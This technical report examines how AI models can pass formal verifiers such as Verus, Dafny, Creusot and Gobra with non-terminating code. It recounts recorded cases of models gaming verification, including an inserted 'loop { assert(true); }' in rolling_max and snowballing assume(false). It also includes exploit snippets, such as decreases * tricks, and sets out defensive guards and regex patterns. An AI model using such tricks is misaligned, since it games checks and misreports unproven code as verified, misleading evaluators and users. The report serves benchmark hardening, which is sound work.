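# Detecting and forbidding non-terminating solutions in benchmarks for model-written verified code

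## What a verifier proves about a program that never returns

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. A function's specification consists of a precondition, which is what the function may assume about its inputs, and a postcondition, which is what it must guarantee when it returns. Together these form the function's contract, and in many tools the programmer writes them as `requires` and `ensures` clauses. A verifier takes the code, the contract and some hints from the programmer, turns the claim that the code meets the contract into logical formulas, and tries to prove them. Many verifiers do this with an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides whether certain kinds of formulas hold.

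Verified code generation hands the programmer's part of this work to a language model. A benchmark supplies the specification, the model writes both the program and the proof, and the benchmark reports the share of tasks on which the verifier accepted the result. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys et al., 2026) describes an agent system of this kind built on Lean, a language for both programs and machine-checked proofs. The paper's best system solved 74% of the tasks in a benchmark named Verina and 62% of those in a translated version of another, Clever. The Verina figure includes tasks where the system proved that no program could meet the specification. Nobody has to read the solutions to produce such a score, so it is only as meaningful as the verifier's acceptance.

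In other tasks the code is fixed and the model adds only the proof. Gloeckle and colleagues contrast their setting with earlier work in the language Dafny, where agents annotate a program and an SMT solver completes the proof. The difference matters because a model that writes the program can write one that never returns. Models have done this, and many verifiers accept such programs.

### Partial and total correctness

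A run that never returns, because of an endless loop or endless recursion, is a case of divergence, or non-termination. Two notions of correctness treat it differently:

- **Partial correctness**: if the precondition holds and the program returns, the postcondition holds. A program that never returns meets this condition trivially.
- **Total correctness**: if the precondition holds, the program returns, and the postcondition then holds.

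Several verifiers prove only partial correctness unless the programmer asks for more. Gobra, a verifier for the language Go, is one of them, and Gobra's *Termination* illustrates the default with a function about as wrong as a function can be:

```
// @ ensures false
func infiniteZero() (res int) {
    for {}
    return 0
}
```

No return value could satisfy the postcondition `false`, but Gobra accepts `infiniteZero` because the loop `for {}` never exits, so there is never a return at which to test the postcondition. This also affects callers, because a verifier of this sort checks one function at a time and uses only the contract of any function being called. After a call to `infiniteZero`, it therefore assumes `false`, from which it can prove anything. In the manual's example, it proves in the caller that the result equals 1, although the only return statement gives 0.

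Gobra treats this as harmless, which is right for the running program because no run reaches the line where the caller makes its claim. It is a serious problem for a benchmark. The function under test doesn't need to contain a loop, because it can call a helper that never returns and whose contract supplies whatever the proof needs.

### Deriving the loophole

The standard account of why this happens goes through Hoare logic, a calculus that Tony Hoare published in 1969. Its statements are triples of the form {P} C {Q}: if P holds before the command C, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. For loops it has one rule, with a premise above the line and a conclusion below it:

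```
      {I and B}  C  {I}
--------------------------------
{I}  while B do C  {I and not B}
```

B is the loop condition, C is the body, and I is the loop invariant, a fact that stays true from one iteration to the next. If C preserves I whenever it starts with I and B both true, then I still holds after the loop. B is also false by then, because a loop of this form exits only when its condition is false.

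Take a loop with the condition `true` and an empty body, `skip`, and choose the weakest possible invariant, `true`.

1. The premise becomes {true and true} skip {true}. It holds, since `skip` changes nothing and `true` is always true.
2. The rule then yields {true} while true do skip {true and not true}.
3. "True and not true" is a contradiction, so the state after the loop satisfies `false`.
4. `False` implies every statement Q, and every precondition P implies `true`. Hoare logic allows a stronger precondition and a weaker postcondition, so {P} while true do skip {Q} holds for any P and Q.

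Q could require that an array be sorted, or that the result be the shortest path through a graph, and the proof would still be four lines long. The proof also covers any code after the loop, because that code's starting assumption is `false`.

The derivation is correct. The triple is true because it covers only runs that finish, and there are none. A verifier that accepts the loop is therefore sound in the usual sense, and its acceptance is not a bug. The mistake is to take "accepted" to mean "computes the answer".

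### What a termination measure adds

To get total correctness, the loop rule needs a further ingredient, the termination measure: a bounded quantity that strictly decreases on each iteration or recursive call. Authors often write the triples of total correctness with square brackets. With t for the measure and n for its value at the start of an iteration, the rule is:

```
[I and B and t = n]  C  [I and t < n]      I and B implies t >= 0
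-----------------------------------------------------------------
              [I]  while B do C  [I and not B]
```

If the integer t starts at k, decreases by at least one in each iteration, and cannot be negative when an iteration begins, the loop body runs at most k + 1 times.

The endless loop fails on the first premise. Its empty body leaves t unchanged, so the premise requires n to be smaller than n, whatever t we choose. If the body does decrease t, the proof fails at a different point. For example, `while true do x := x - 1` decreases the measure x, an unbounded integer. But the second premise requires the invariant to guarantee x ≥ 0, because the condition `true` contributes nothing, and the body breaks that invariant when run from x = 0.

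Kani, another Rust verifier, divides the argument for a loop into four obligations: the invariant holds at the start, the body preserves it, the invariant gives the desired result on exit, and a measure decreases towards a bound. Kani checks the measure only when the programmer supplies one, and otherwise proves only partial correctness. Logika, the verifier that Kansas State University uses in teaching, has no built-in termination check, so students have to add assertions that check termination.

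For ordinary loops, the measure is often easy to find. A loop that counts i up to n has the measure n − i, and GPT-5 supplied that measure for a sum over odd numbers in an example from Gloeckle and colleagues, whose system requires measures. The measure must be non-negative only while the loop is still running. Dafny's *Termination* gives a loop that increases i from 0 in steps of five while i is below 11. The measure 11 − i takes the values 11, 6, 1 and finally −4, which is allowed because the loop condition is false by then. In SPARK, a verifiable subset of Ada, the measure may also increase. AdaCore, the company behind SPARK, points out that a quantity with a largest possible value cannot rise forever.

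When no single number works as a termination measure, a tuple often does. Verifiers compare tuples in dictionary order, so a later entry counts only when the earlier ones are unchanged. The Ackermann function, a standard example of deep recursion on two arguments m and n, needs the pair (m, n) because each recursive call either lowers m, after which n may be anything, or keeps m and lowers n. The general notion is a ranking function, which maps program states to a well-ordered set, such as the natural numbers, so that every step of the program moves to a smaller element. Urban's *Termination Analysis* associates ranking functions with Alan Turing and Robert Floyd.

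Measures also catch loops that nobody intended. Gobra shows a binary search with one mistake. When the middle element is too small, the code sets the lower end of the search range to the middle position instead of one past it. Searching for 8 in the list 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, it narrows the range to the single position 5, finds the value 5 there, sets the lower end to 5 again, and repeats this forever. The function still verifies under partial correctness, with a full and sensible postcondition. Given the length of the remaining range as a measure, Gobra reports that the function might not terminate. A benchmark that checks only partial correctness would therefore pass accidental endless loops like this one as well as deliberate ones, and its score would not distinguish them.

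Requiring a termination measure is not enough if the language lets the author skip the termination proof. In Gobra, the annotation `decreases _` makes the verifier assume termination without checking it. An example in the manual puts this annotation on a faulty Fibonacci function that calls itself with an unchanged argument. A caller that never gets past the call to this function then verifies as terminating. The annotation is an escape hatch, a feature that makes a verifier accept a claim without proof. It has legitimate uses, such as when another tool has already proved termination, but a model under test should not need it.

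### The same result in Dijkstra's terms

Edsger Dijkstra's version of the theory works backwards from the postcondition. The weakest precondition of a program C and a postcondition Q, written wp(C, Q), describes all starting states from which C is certain to finish with Q true. The weakest liberal precondition, wlp(C, Q), does not require C to finish, so it describes all starting states from which C either diverges or ends with Q true.

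For a loop, both are solutions X of one equation, as long as the body itself always finishes:

X = (B implies wp(C, X)) and (not B implies Q)

In words: if the loop goes round again, the body must lead back to a state that satisfies X, and if it stops, Q must already hold. Put in the endless loop. B is `true`, so the second part drops out. The body does nothing, so wp(skip, X) is just X. What remains is X = X, which every condition satisfies. Partial correctness takes the weakest solution and total correctness the strongest, so for every postcondition Q:

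- wlp(while true do skip, Q) = true
- wp(while true do skip, Q) = false

To accept a solution, a verifier must show that the task's precondition implies the solution's weakest precondition. For an endless loop, the weakest precondition is `true` under partial correctness and `false` under total correctness. Every precondition implies `true`, so under partial correctness the loop solves every task in the benchmark. Under total correctness, it solves only tasks with a broken specification, where no input can meet the precondition.

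Total correctness is partial correctness plus termination. Formally, wp(C, Q) is the conjunction of wlp(C, Q) and wp(C, true), and wp(C, true) requires only that C terminate. A benchmark can therefore add a termination requirement without rewriting its existing postconditions.

### A function that should return 42

Creusot, a verifier for Rust, documents the loophole openly. Creusot's *Quickstart* warns that the default "may lead to surprising situations" and gives this function, which Creusot accepts:

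```
#[ensures(result@ == 42)]
fn nonsense() -> u64 {
    while true {}
    1
}
```

The final `1` satisfies the Rust compiler, which requires the body to end in a value of the declared type. If the function returned, it would return the wrong number.

The proof succeeds because of how Creusot handles loops. Creusot's *Loop invariants* explains that the tool splits the function into three loop-free pieces and checks each separately. The invariant defaults to `true` if the author doesn't give one. For `nonsense`, the checks are as follows.

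| Piece of code | Assumed | To prove |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop (nothing) | true | true |
| Loop body (empty) | true and true | true |
| After the loop (result is 1) | true and not true | 1 = 42 |

The proof obligation in the last row is to derive 1 = 42 from a contradiction, which an SMT solver does immediately. This is the same Hoare derivation, done automatically. The model doesn't have to invent an invariant and only needs to write one line of code.

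Creusot rejects the function if it has the attribute `terminates`. The *Quickstart* text predates release 0.9.0, which renamed the tool's library from `creusot_contracts` to `creusot_std` (Creusot, 2026). In the renamed library the attribute is `check(terminates)`. According to Creusot's *Attribute Macro check*, a function with this attribute may contain no loops or recursion, and may call only functions that have passed the same check or the stricter one for ghost code. The older *Quickstart* text allows a function to call itself if the author supplies a measure, which Creusot calls a variant.

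The documentation is inconsistent on loops. The Creusot library source repeats the ban, yet its entry for `variant` shows a function marked `check(terminates)` that contains a `while` loop with a measure. Someone building a benchmark on Creusot should try both cases on the release they intend to use. `nonsense` should fail on either reading, because it contains a loop for which no measure exists. But the two readings affect honest solutions very differently. If the ban on loops stands, requiring the attribute would also reject a plain `while` loop that adds up the numbers from 0 to n, which is the first worked exercise in Creusot's tutorial.

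### Why verifiers allow divergence in executable code

Some programs should not stop, such as a web server that keeps answering requests (an example in an earlier edition of Gobra's *Termination*), a stream processor (an example from Dafny), or an event loop. Total correctness is the wrong requirement for these programs because it includes termination.

Other programs probably stop, but nobody has proved that they do. Dafny's example halves a number when it is even, triples it and adds one when it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. The claim that this ends for every starting number is the Collatz conjecture, which is still an open problem.

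Proving termination also takes effort. Termination is undecidable in general, so no tool can settle every case. AdaCore says that loops outside the common patterns usually need a complex argument that a tool is unlikely to find by itself. Researchers are still working on automating such arguments. For example, *LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification* uses language models to guess bounds on the number of iterations and a sound procedure to check the guesses.

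These are good reasons for a general-purpose verifier to default to partial correctness, but they matter little for most benchmark tasks. Unlike a web server, a function that sorts an array or finds an element's position is supposed to return, and Gobra's manual says that termination is usually not hard to prove for functions people write in practice.

### Why ghost code must terminate

The tools that accept an endless loop in executable code, which the compiler turns into a running program, reject one in specifications and in ghost code, which exists only for the proof and which the compiler erases. Verus' *Lightweight termination checking* describes the same rule for Verus, another Rust verifier, in which executable functions may run forever but specification and proof functions must always terminate.

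For specification functions the reason is that the verifier treats the definition as an equation, true for all inputs. Verus' *Recursive functions, decreases, fuel* gives the smallest example of what can go wrong, a function defined as itself plus one:

```
spec fn bogus(i: int) -> int {
    bogus(i) + 1
}
```

If Verus accepted this definition, it would have the equation bogus(3) = bogus(3) + 1, and subtracting bogus(3) from both sides gives 0 = 1, which is `false`. The `false` after an endless loop holds only at a point that no run reaches, but this one would be available everywhere and could be used to prove any claim about any function in the project, including functions that do return. Verus rejects the definition because the recursive call does not decrease anything. F*'s *Proofs of termination* makes the same argument for F*, a language in which proofs are programs. Without a termination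 check, a function that only calls itself could have the type `False`, and calling it would count as a proof of falsehood.

Non-termination causes a different problem in ghost code, because the compiler erases that code. In *The spirit of ghost code*, Filliâtre, Gondelman and Paskevich require that deleting ghost code make no observable difference to what the program does, so ghost code may not diverge. Suppose the loop in `nonsense` stood inside a ghost block and Creusot allowed it. The verifier would assume `false` after the block and accept the postcondition as before. The compiler would then delete the block, and the program would run, finish, and return 1. The verified statement would be false of a real run, which cannot happen with the executable version because it never returns. Creusot prevents this by forbidding ghost blocks to run indefinitely or to call functions that might. F*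 has a similar rule for recursive ghost functions in Pulse, its language for imperative programs. Programmers must prove that these functions terminate on all inputs because they would otherwise be unsound, as F*'s *Ghost Computations* explains.

Tasks in which the model only adds proof to fixed code are much less exposed to non-terminating solutions, because the model writes only annotations and ghost code, for which the verifier already requires termination. This protection holds only if the benchmark checks that the model left the executable code unchanged. Otherwise, the model could insert `while true {}` into the program.

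## Recorded cases of models passing verification with an endless loop

At least two research projects have recorded language models getting a program past a verifier by making it run forever. Both projects used Verus, and in both the model was producing examples for later rounds of generation or training. The tasks closely resemble benchmark tasks, though neither case comes from a benchmark run. One project published the code.

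### From `assume(false)` to endless loops

In *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024), Llama 3.1 70B translates Dafny programs into Verus. The system collects the translations that Verus accepts and shows the model a random selection of them as examples in the next round, without changing the model's weights. Because the model writes the specification as well as the program and the proof, Verus can accept an unfaithful translation. A critique stage, which combines text filters with further calls to the model, therefore removes suspicious translations before they can serve as examples.

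Aggarwal and colleagues tested what the critique stage contributes by running the process without it on 100 programs from DafnyBench, a collection of verified Dafny programs. The system translated a large fraction of them, but mainly by using `assume(false)`. This statement makes Verus take `false` as given from that point on, so everything after it verifies. Human developers use it to debug unfinished proofs. At first only one translation contained it, but that translation became an example for later ones, and soon the model was adding the statement to every program. The researchers call this a snowballing effect.

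There is less evidence for endless loops, which appear in a figure caption but not in the main text's discussion of specification gaps and degenerate translations. According to the caption, the model first used debug statements continuously. After the researchers fixed that, it used other tricks, including trivial specifications and rare debug statements "such as allowing infinite loops". The experiment measured snowballing only for `assume(false)`, but loops could plausibly spread in the same way, since any accepted program could become an example.

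It is also unclear what the caption means by a debug statement that allows infinite loops, because Verus accepted such loops without one at the time. In the same paper, Verus accepted a `while` loop with no termination measure in a function that removes duplicates from a sorted list, so it would have accepted an ordinary endless loop too.

The system's benchmark scores come from a separate evaluation, in which the model wrote code and proofs for human-written specifications. A task counted as solved if Verus accepted any of up to 256 candidates. The system solved 32.9% of HumanEval and 65.7% of MBPP, two sets of small programming problems adapted for Verus. As the paper describes it, this evaluation did not include the critique stage, so an endless loop that Verus accepted would have counted as a solution. Nothing indicates that this happened, and the examples in the model's prompt had passed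 the critique stage.

### A correct program that no longer returns

The second case is from *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), which presents VeruSyn, a pipeline in which fine-tuned models write millions of Rust programs with Verus proofs to train a cheaper model. The paper's appendix on cheating includes the function below. The comments were added for this report, and one replaces the body of the first loop.

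```
fn rolling_max(numbers: Vec<i32>) -> (result: Vec<i32>)
    ensures
        result.len() == numbers.len(),
        forall|i: int| 0 <= i < numbers.len()
            ==> result[i] == seq_max(numbers@.take(i + 1)),
{
    let mut max_so_far = i32::MIN;
    let mut result = Vec::with_capacity(numbers.len());
    for pos in 0..numbers.len()   // no invariant
    {
        // raise max_so_far if numbers[pos] is larger,
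        // then append max_so_far to result
    }
    loop { assert(true); }        // the model's "proof"
    result
}
```

For each position in the list, the function should return the largest number up to that point, so the input 3, 1, 4 should give 3, 3, 4. The postcondition expresses this with `seq_max`, a recursive specification function that finds the maximum of a sequence by comparing the last element with the maximum of the rest. The expression `numbers@.take(i + 1)` means the first i + 1 elements.

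The first loop does this correctly. It starts `max_so_far` at the smallest 32-bit integer, the value `seq_max` gives for an empty sequence, and updates it on each iteration exactly as the recursive definition does. Without the second loop, the function would return the right answer on every input.

Verus could not have proved that, however, because the first loop has no invariant. After a loop, the verifier knows only what the invariant states about the variables that the loop changed. Here it knows nothing about the contents of `result`, and not even its length. An honest proof would need an invariant with three parts:

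- `result` has `pos` elements.
- `max_so_far` equals `seq_max` of the first `pos` numbers.
- Every element already in `result` satisfies the postcondition.

It would probably also need a hint that dropping the last of the first `pos + 1` numbers leaves the first `pos`. When the loop ends, `pos` equals the length of the input, and the first and third parts become the postcondition.

The model added `loop { assert(true); }` instead. A Rust `loop` without a `break` or `return` never exits, so the verifier assumes `false` after it, and the postcondition follows by the derivation in the previous section. An empty loop body would work equally well.

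The loop has the same effect on the proof as putting `assume(false)` in that position, but a filter that searches for the word `assume` would miss it. With `assume(false)`, the compiled function would still return the right maxima, so it would pass any test of its output. The loop instead turns a correct but unproved program into a proved one that never returns, which a single test run would reveal.

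In VeruSyn, the model receives a Rust program and is supposed to add only the proof, not executable code, yet the listing's caption describes the added loop as that proof. A model can still pass a proof-only task this way when nobody checks that the executable code is unchanged. VeruSyn compares specifications before and after and looks for added assumptions, but neither check would catch a new loop in the function body. To guard against such loops, the project relies on a later Verus release that requires termination measures.

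According to *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, fine-tuned models, especially smaller ones, are prone to cheating, and a model trained on unfiltered output will "cheat more and more". The same feedback occurs in AlphaVerus, but through examples in the prompt instead of training. Both claims are plausible, but the appendix doesn't report cheating rates by model size or compare filtered with unfiltered training. It also doesn't name the model that wrote `rolling_max`.

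### How often models do this

Neither project's account of cheating gives a rate for endless loops. The VeruSyn appendix lists changes to the specification as the most common pattern and added assumptions as another common one, but does not indicate how common endless loops are.

VeruSyn's dataset gives a rough upper bound on the share of verified programs whose proofs depended on an endless loop. It contained 7.7 million verified programs before the project moved it to the Verus release that requires termination measures, and 6.9 million afterwards. Programs that depended on an endless loop should have dropped out, unless the language model that updated the failing programs happened to supply a real proof. They therefore made up at most about a tenth of the dataset. The true share could be far smaller, because the update also removed legitimate programs for which the model found no measure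 or which it failed to adapt to other changes in Verus.

Benchmark scores also limit how often a model could have used the exploit. A model that used endless loops freely would solve nearly every task. AlphaVerus solved a third of the HumanEval tasks, so it was clearly not doing that, though some of its solutions could still contain endless loops.

Even a very low rate per attempt can matter when a benchmark allows many attempts. If a model adds an endless loop with probability p, and its k attempts at a task are independent, the chance that at least one attempt contains the exploit is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.1%, this gives:

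| Attempts per task | Setting that uses this number | Chance of at least one exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | single attempt | 0.1% |
| 100 | VeruSyn without debugging | 9.5% |
| 256 | AlphaVerus | 23% |
| 600 | VeruSyn with debugging | 45% |

Real attempts at the same task resemble each other, so the true figures would be lower. Still, if nothing filters out endless loops, an exploit that reviewers would almost never see in single outputs could account for a noticeable share of solved tasks. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* justifies repeated sampling on the grounds that Verus recognises correct proofs without false positives, but `rolling_max` is a counterexample for Verus releases that accept endless loops.

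Researchers have so far manually inspected too few solutions to settle whether models pass verification with endless loops. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested nine models on tasks in Dafny, Verus and Lean in which the model writes both code and proof. They checked automatically for cheating, and the examples they list include `assume(false)`, its Lean counterpart `sorry`, and postconditions replaced by `true`, but not endless loops. They also read five randomly chosen successful solutions for each combination of language and data source, and found no cheating beyond what the automatic check had caught. The Verus tasks came from eight sources, so they read about 40 Verus solutions. Finding no case in 40 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 7%. This makes widespread use of the exploit unlikely in those results but doesn't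 rule out occasional use.

### Training on the verifier's verdict

When a model is trained on whatever the verifier accepts, an exploit that works once can become more frequent. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) describes such a system, built on a 3-billion-parameter model. One part proposes specifications, another writes programs with proofs, and the solutions that Verus accepts become training data. The paper calls this a "sound, non-exploitable training signal".

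The signal is sound, but a model can still exploit it if the specifications require only partial correctness. The exploit was available to this model only if its version of Verus did not require termination measures.

The signal is useful. On one of the three test sets, training on all solutions instead of only the accepted ones cut the share of tasks solved at the first attempt from 65.6% to 31.8%. The paper's analyses do not examine whether accepted solutions terminate. Its scores suggest the model did not come to rely on the exploit, since it solved only 19% of the HumanEval tasks at the first attempt even after training on those same specifications.

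*SpecRL* (2026) guards more carefully against gaming the reward in a related task, where the model writes specifications for existing programs. An output receives no reward if it contains an `assume` statement, changes the implementation, or gives a vacuous specification such as `ensures true`. Without the last rule, an empty specification that verifies could score higher than a serious attempt that fails. Endless loops create the same incentive, because a program with an endless loop before its return scores higher than a genuine solution with an incomplete invariant. The safeguards do not mention loops, but the rule against changing the implementation keeps them out of the executable code. That rule cannot be applied when the model has to write the implementation.

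### Demonstrations that people constructed

The endless functions from the Gobra and Creusot manuals in the previous section were written by people to illustrate how the tools behave. They show that a verifier can accept such a function, not that a model has submitted one. The same is true of *Proving False in Object-Oriented Verification Programs by Exploiting Non-Termination* (2022), which demonstrates a subtler trick in Dafny, the hardest to fool of the three tools it examines. The central part is this class:

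```
class Omega {
  const omega: Omega -> Uninhabited
  constructor() { omega := (o: Omega) => o.omega(o); }
}
```

`Uninhabited` is a type with a function `get` whose postcondition is `false`, so it should be impossible to create an object of that type. Each `Omega` object stores a function whose declared return type is `Uninhabited`. This function takes an `Omega` object and applies that object's own stored function to it, so the call `o.omega(o)` repeats itself forever and never returns. Dafny does not detect the recursion because the call goes through a stored value instead of a function's name. It therefore accepts that the call returns an `Uninhabited` object, and calling `get` on that object lets it prove `false`.

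The demonstration makes that call in ghost code, so the compiled method would return even though its postcondition is `false`. Unlike Verus' acceptance of `rolling_max`, this is a soundness error in Dafny as of 2022. The example also shows that screening model output for loops and for functions that call themselves by name can miss non-terminating code.

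## Banning "decreases *" in Dafny benchmarks

Dafny rejects the endless loops that Gobra and Creusot accept by default. It requires a termination proof for every loop and recursive call unless the author writes `decreases *`. A Dafny benchmark therefore checks total correctness by default, and its builder mainly has to stop the model from using `decreases *`.

### What Dafny requires by default

The termination proof needs a measure, which the author can write in a `decreases` clause. The author can often omit the clause because Dafny guesses a measure. Dafny's *Termination* explains that the guess for a loop with a condition of the form A < B is B − A. For a recursive function or method, the guess is usually the list of parameters in the order given, compared as a tuple.

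According to the Dafny reference manual, Dafny also extends every method's measure at both ends. At the front, it adds the module's position in the dependency order and the method's position in the call graph. A method that isn't recursive ranks above everything it calls, so an ordinary call to a helper lowers the measure without any annotation. At the end, Dafny adds a fictitious value ⊤ that is larger than any value a program can produce.

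The guess sometimes fails on honest code. In one of the manual's examples, a method A(x) calls B(x), and B(x) calls A(x − 1) unless x is zero. The calls clearly come to an end. But if both methods have the measure x, the call from A to B doesn't lower it, and the proof fails. Writing `decreases x, 0` on B is enough to repair this:

- The call from A to B goes from (x, ⊤) to (x, 0, ⊤), which is smaller because 0 is below ⊤.
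- The call from B to A goes from (x, 0, ⊤) to (x − 1, ⊤), which is smaller because x − 1 is below x.

A model that doesn't know this trick could lose a correct solution, but the effect is limited, at least on current benchmarks. In the experiments of Bursuc and colleagues, 82% of the Dafny tasks were solved by at least one of nine models, so missing measures can explain at most the remaining 18%. Most of those failures probably have other causes.

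### What the star switches off

`decreases *` makes Dafny skip the termination proof for a loop or method. The star must stand alone, so `decreases n, *` is an error. Dafny allows it on loops and compiled methods, but not on functions or ghost methods, including lemmas (ghost methods that state and prove a fact), because non-termination there would make the logic unsound.

The following method uses the star to prove that an integer is greater than itself:

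```
method Impossible() returns (m: int)
  ensures m > m
  decreases *
{
  while true
    decreases *
  { }
  m := 0;
}
```

The postcondition follows from the contradiction after the loop, just as it did for Creusot's `nonsense`. Small changes to the method show what the star contributes:

- **Without either star**, Dafny needs a measure for the loop. The condition `true` isn't a comparison from which it could guess one, and an endless loop has none that the author could supply.
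- **With the star on the loop only**, Dafny rejects the method, because a method that contains a possibly non-terminating loop must itself carry the star.
- **With a recursive call in place of the loop and no star**, Dafny compares the method's measure with itself and finds no decrease.

A method that calls `Impossible` could prove anything after the call, but Dafny accepts the call only if the caller also has `decreases *`. The same rule applies to that method's callers, and so on up the chain of calls. Gobra requires no such annotation on functions that call `infiniteZero`, so a reader would have to look up every helper they call to find the problem.

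### Why an unstarred signature blocks the loop

In most tasks the benchmark supplies the method's signature and contract, and the model writes the body. If the contract has no `decreases *` and the model can't change it, the propagation rule already prevents the exploit, because the body can't contain a loop marked `decreases *` or call a method marked that way.

A model may write a helper method with `decreases *`, an endless loop and the postcondition `false`, and Dafny will verify it. But the task's method can't call this helper, either directly or through other helpers, so the helper is dead code. It can't contribute to the proof through a lemma or function either, since those can't be declared with `decreases *`.

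The argument depends on Dafny checking the body of every helper. A method with the attribute `{:axiom}` needs no body, and Dafny assumes its postcondition without proof. Calling such a helper with the postcondition `false` and no `decreases *` would let Dafny verify any postcondition of the task's method, so a benchmark that relies on the signature still has to ban `{:axiom}` and `assume`.

The argument also assumes that the signature really is fixed, which is easy to get wrong. In the vericoding benchmark, the name that Bursuc and colleagues give their collection, a Dafny task has one marked section for the contract and another for the code. The prompt tells the model to include the opening and closing braces in the code section. The model's text therefore starts right after the last line of the contract, and Dafny accepts contract clauses in any order. In a task laid out this way that asks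 for the largest element of a sequence, a model could write this:

```
method Largest(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures m in s
  ensures forall x :: x in s ==> x <= m
// the model's text starts here
  decreases *
{
  while true
    decreases *
  { }
}
```

The contract section is unchanged, but the method now has `decreases *` and verifies. A model could also add `requires false` in the same place, which would work without a loop. Nothing in the paper suggests that a model did either, and the benchmark's pattern check, discussed below, may reject such text. A safer template would supply the opening brace instead of leaving it to the model.

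Another option is to let Dafny enforce the rule by adding a caller that the model doesn't control:

```
method Check(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures m in s
  ensures forall x :: x in s ==> x <= m
{
  m := Largest(s);
}
```

`Check` isn't marked `decreases *`, so Dafny rejects the file if `Largest` is, however the model added it. `Check` also repeats the original contract, so Dafny can't verify the call if the model strengthened the precondition of `Largest`, and can't prove the postcondition of `Check` if the model weakened that of `Largest`. For methods that change memory, the wrapper also needs the original `modifies` clause.

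The wrapper should come last in the file. Bursuc and colleagues anticipated that a model could comment out the contract by opening a comment in a section before it and closing the comment in a section after it, though they never saw a model do this. If the wrapper is last, the model has no later section in which to close the comment.

Some tasks legitimately have `decreases *` in the original signature. Dafny's own example is the Collatz loop, which nobody has proved to terminate. Dafny accepts an endless loop as a valid solution to such a task, so a benchmark should either drop the task or remove the star and confirm that a solution still exists. The risk is greatest for tasks taken from existing code. DafnyBench, for instance, includes programs from GitHub, which may use `decreases *` for good reasons.

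### Writing the ban as a text pattern

When the model returns a whole file instead of filling in a section, a search for `decreases *` is the simplest guard. It is also useful alongside a wrapper, because it can give the model a clearer error message. But the obvious ways to write the search all make mistakes. The table compares three patterns:

- **Literal**: the exact text `decreases *`, with one space.
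- **Loose**: the regular expression `decreases.*\*`, which finds a star anywhere later on the same line.
- **Adjacent**: the regular expression `\bdecreases\s*\*`, after replacing every comment with a space. It finds a star that follows the keyword with nothing but spaces or line breaks in between.

| Text in the solution | Should the ban apply? | Literal | Loose | Adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
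| `decreases *` | yes | match | match | match |
| `decreases*` | yes | **no match** | match | match |
| `decreases`, then `*` on the next line | yes | **no match** | **no match** | match |
| `decreases /* x */ *` | yes | **no match** | match | match |
| `decreases {:x} *` | yes | **no match** | match | **no match** |
| `decreases n * m` | no | no match | **match** | no match |
| `// no decreases * needed` | no | **match** | **match** | no match |

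The loose pattern is the worst choice for legitimate solutions because it also flags products such as `n * m`, which are valid termination measures. The adjacent pattern avoids this by matching only a star directly after the keyword, which must be the wildcard because a Dafny expression can't begin with a star.

The row with `{:x}` is less obvious. Dafny lets authors attach attributes to a `decreases` clause, and an attribute may have any name, including one that means nothing to the tool. An attribute between the keyword and the star defeats the adjacent pattern. This version allows for simple attributes:

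```
\bdecreases\s*(\{:[^}]*\}\s*)*\*
```

It still fails if an attribute's argument contains a closing brace, as a set such as `{1}` does.

Removing comments introduces errors of its own. Consider this line:

```
var s := "//"; while true decreases * { }
```

A script that deletes everything from `//` to the end of the line will also delete a `decreases *` that follows a string containing `//` on the same line, although Dafny still parses the clause as code. To avoid this, the script has to recognise strings and comments in the same pass. It also has to recognise character literals, since `'"'` contains a quotation mark that doesn't start a string, so the builder ends up writing a small parser.

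Dafny already has a parser. A check on the parsed program can test whether the `decreases` clause of each loop and method is the wildcard. The parser handles spacing, comments, strings and attributes, and it distinguishes a wildcard from a product. However, this check depends on Dafny's internal code, which can change between releases. A check on the parsed program can also compare the whole contract with the original, as the next section describes for Verus.

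For most benchmarks, the wrapper seems the better main guard because it relies on a rule that Dafny enforces and doesn't require knowing Dafny's syntax. The text pattern can then be simple. If it misses an unusual spelling of `decreases *`, the wrapper will still reject the solution, and if it matches a comment, the model can remove the comment and try again.

Any guard needs to be tested on solutions that ought to fail. *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*, a forum post about adding SPARK tasks to the vericoding repository, describes a negative control that confirms the harness rejects wrong bodies, assumptions, code with SPARK switched off, and syntax errors. The contributor's setup also fails any submission for which the prover produced no checks, a mistake the contributor had made once. For Dafny, the control set should include `Impossible` and each spelling in the table that the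 ban should catch.

### What existing Dafny benchmarks enforce

The vericoding benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, of which 10,868 remained after compilation and quality checks. Its prompts tell the model which constructs to avoid:

| Language | Specifications | Constructs that the prompts tell the model to avoid | Tasks solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | `{:axiom}`, `assume` | 82% |
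| Verus | 2,334 | `assume`, `unimplemented!()` | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | `sorry`, `admit`, `axiom`, `unsafe`, `Unchecked.cast`, `@[extern]` | 27% |

The success rates cover only tasks that passed the quality checks. The Lean figure also leaves out 4,006 tasks from FVAPPS, which Bursuc and colleagues report separately because its specifications are weaker.

These lists are instructions to the model, and they vary in strictness. The Dafny and Verus prompts forbid such bypasses "or other verification shortcuts", which a model might or might not take to include `decreases *`. The Lean prompts ask the model to avoid or minimise them, and allow `sorry` temporarily but not in the final answer.

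A separate script enforces some rules by searching each attempt for known ways of bypassing the proof. A solution counts only if it passes both this script and the verifier. If it fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, with five attempts in total for most tasks and ten for a set on large-number arithmetic. The paper gives only examples of what the script searches for. Bursuc and colleagues describe some of the scripts in their repository as stripped-down versions of the originals, so the public code may not match what ran in the experiments.

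The paper never mentions `decreases *`, either in its prompts or in its discussion of cheating. The only visible protection is the contract, which doesn't include `decreases *` in any of the paper's example tasks. The reported Dafny scores are probably sound in this respect, because a model would have had to add the clause before the method's opening brace, despite being told to supply only the method body. The small manual inspection described in the previous section also found no cheating in the Dafny solutions.

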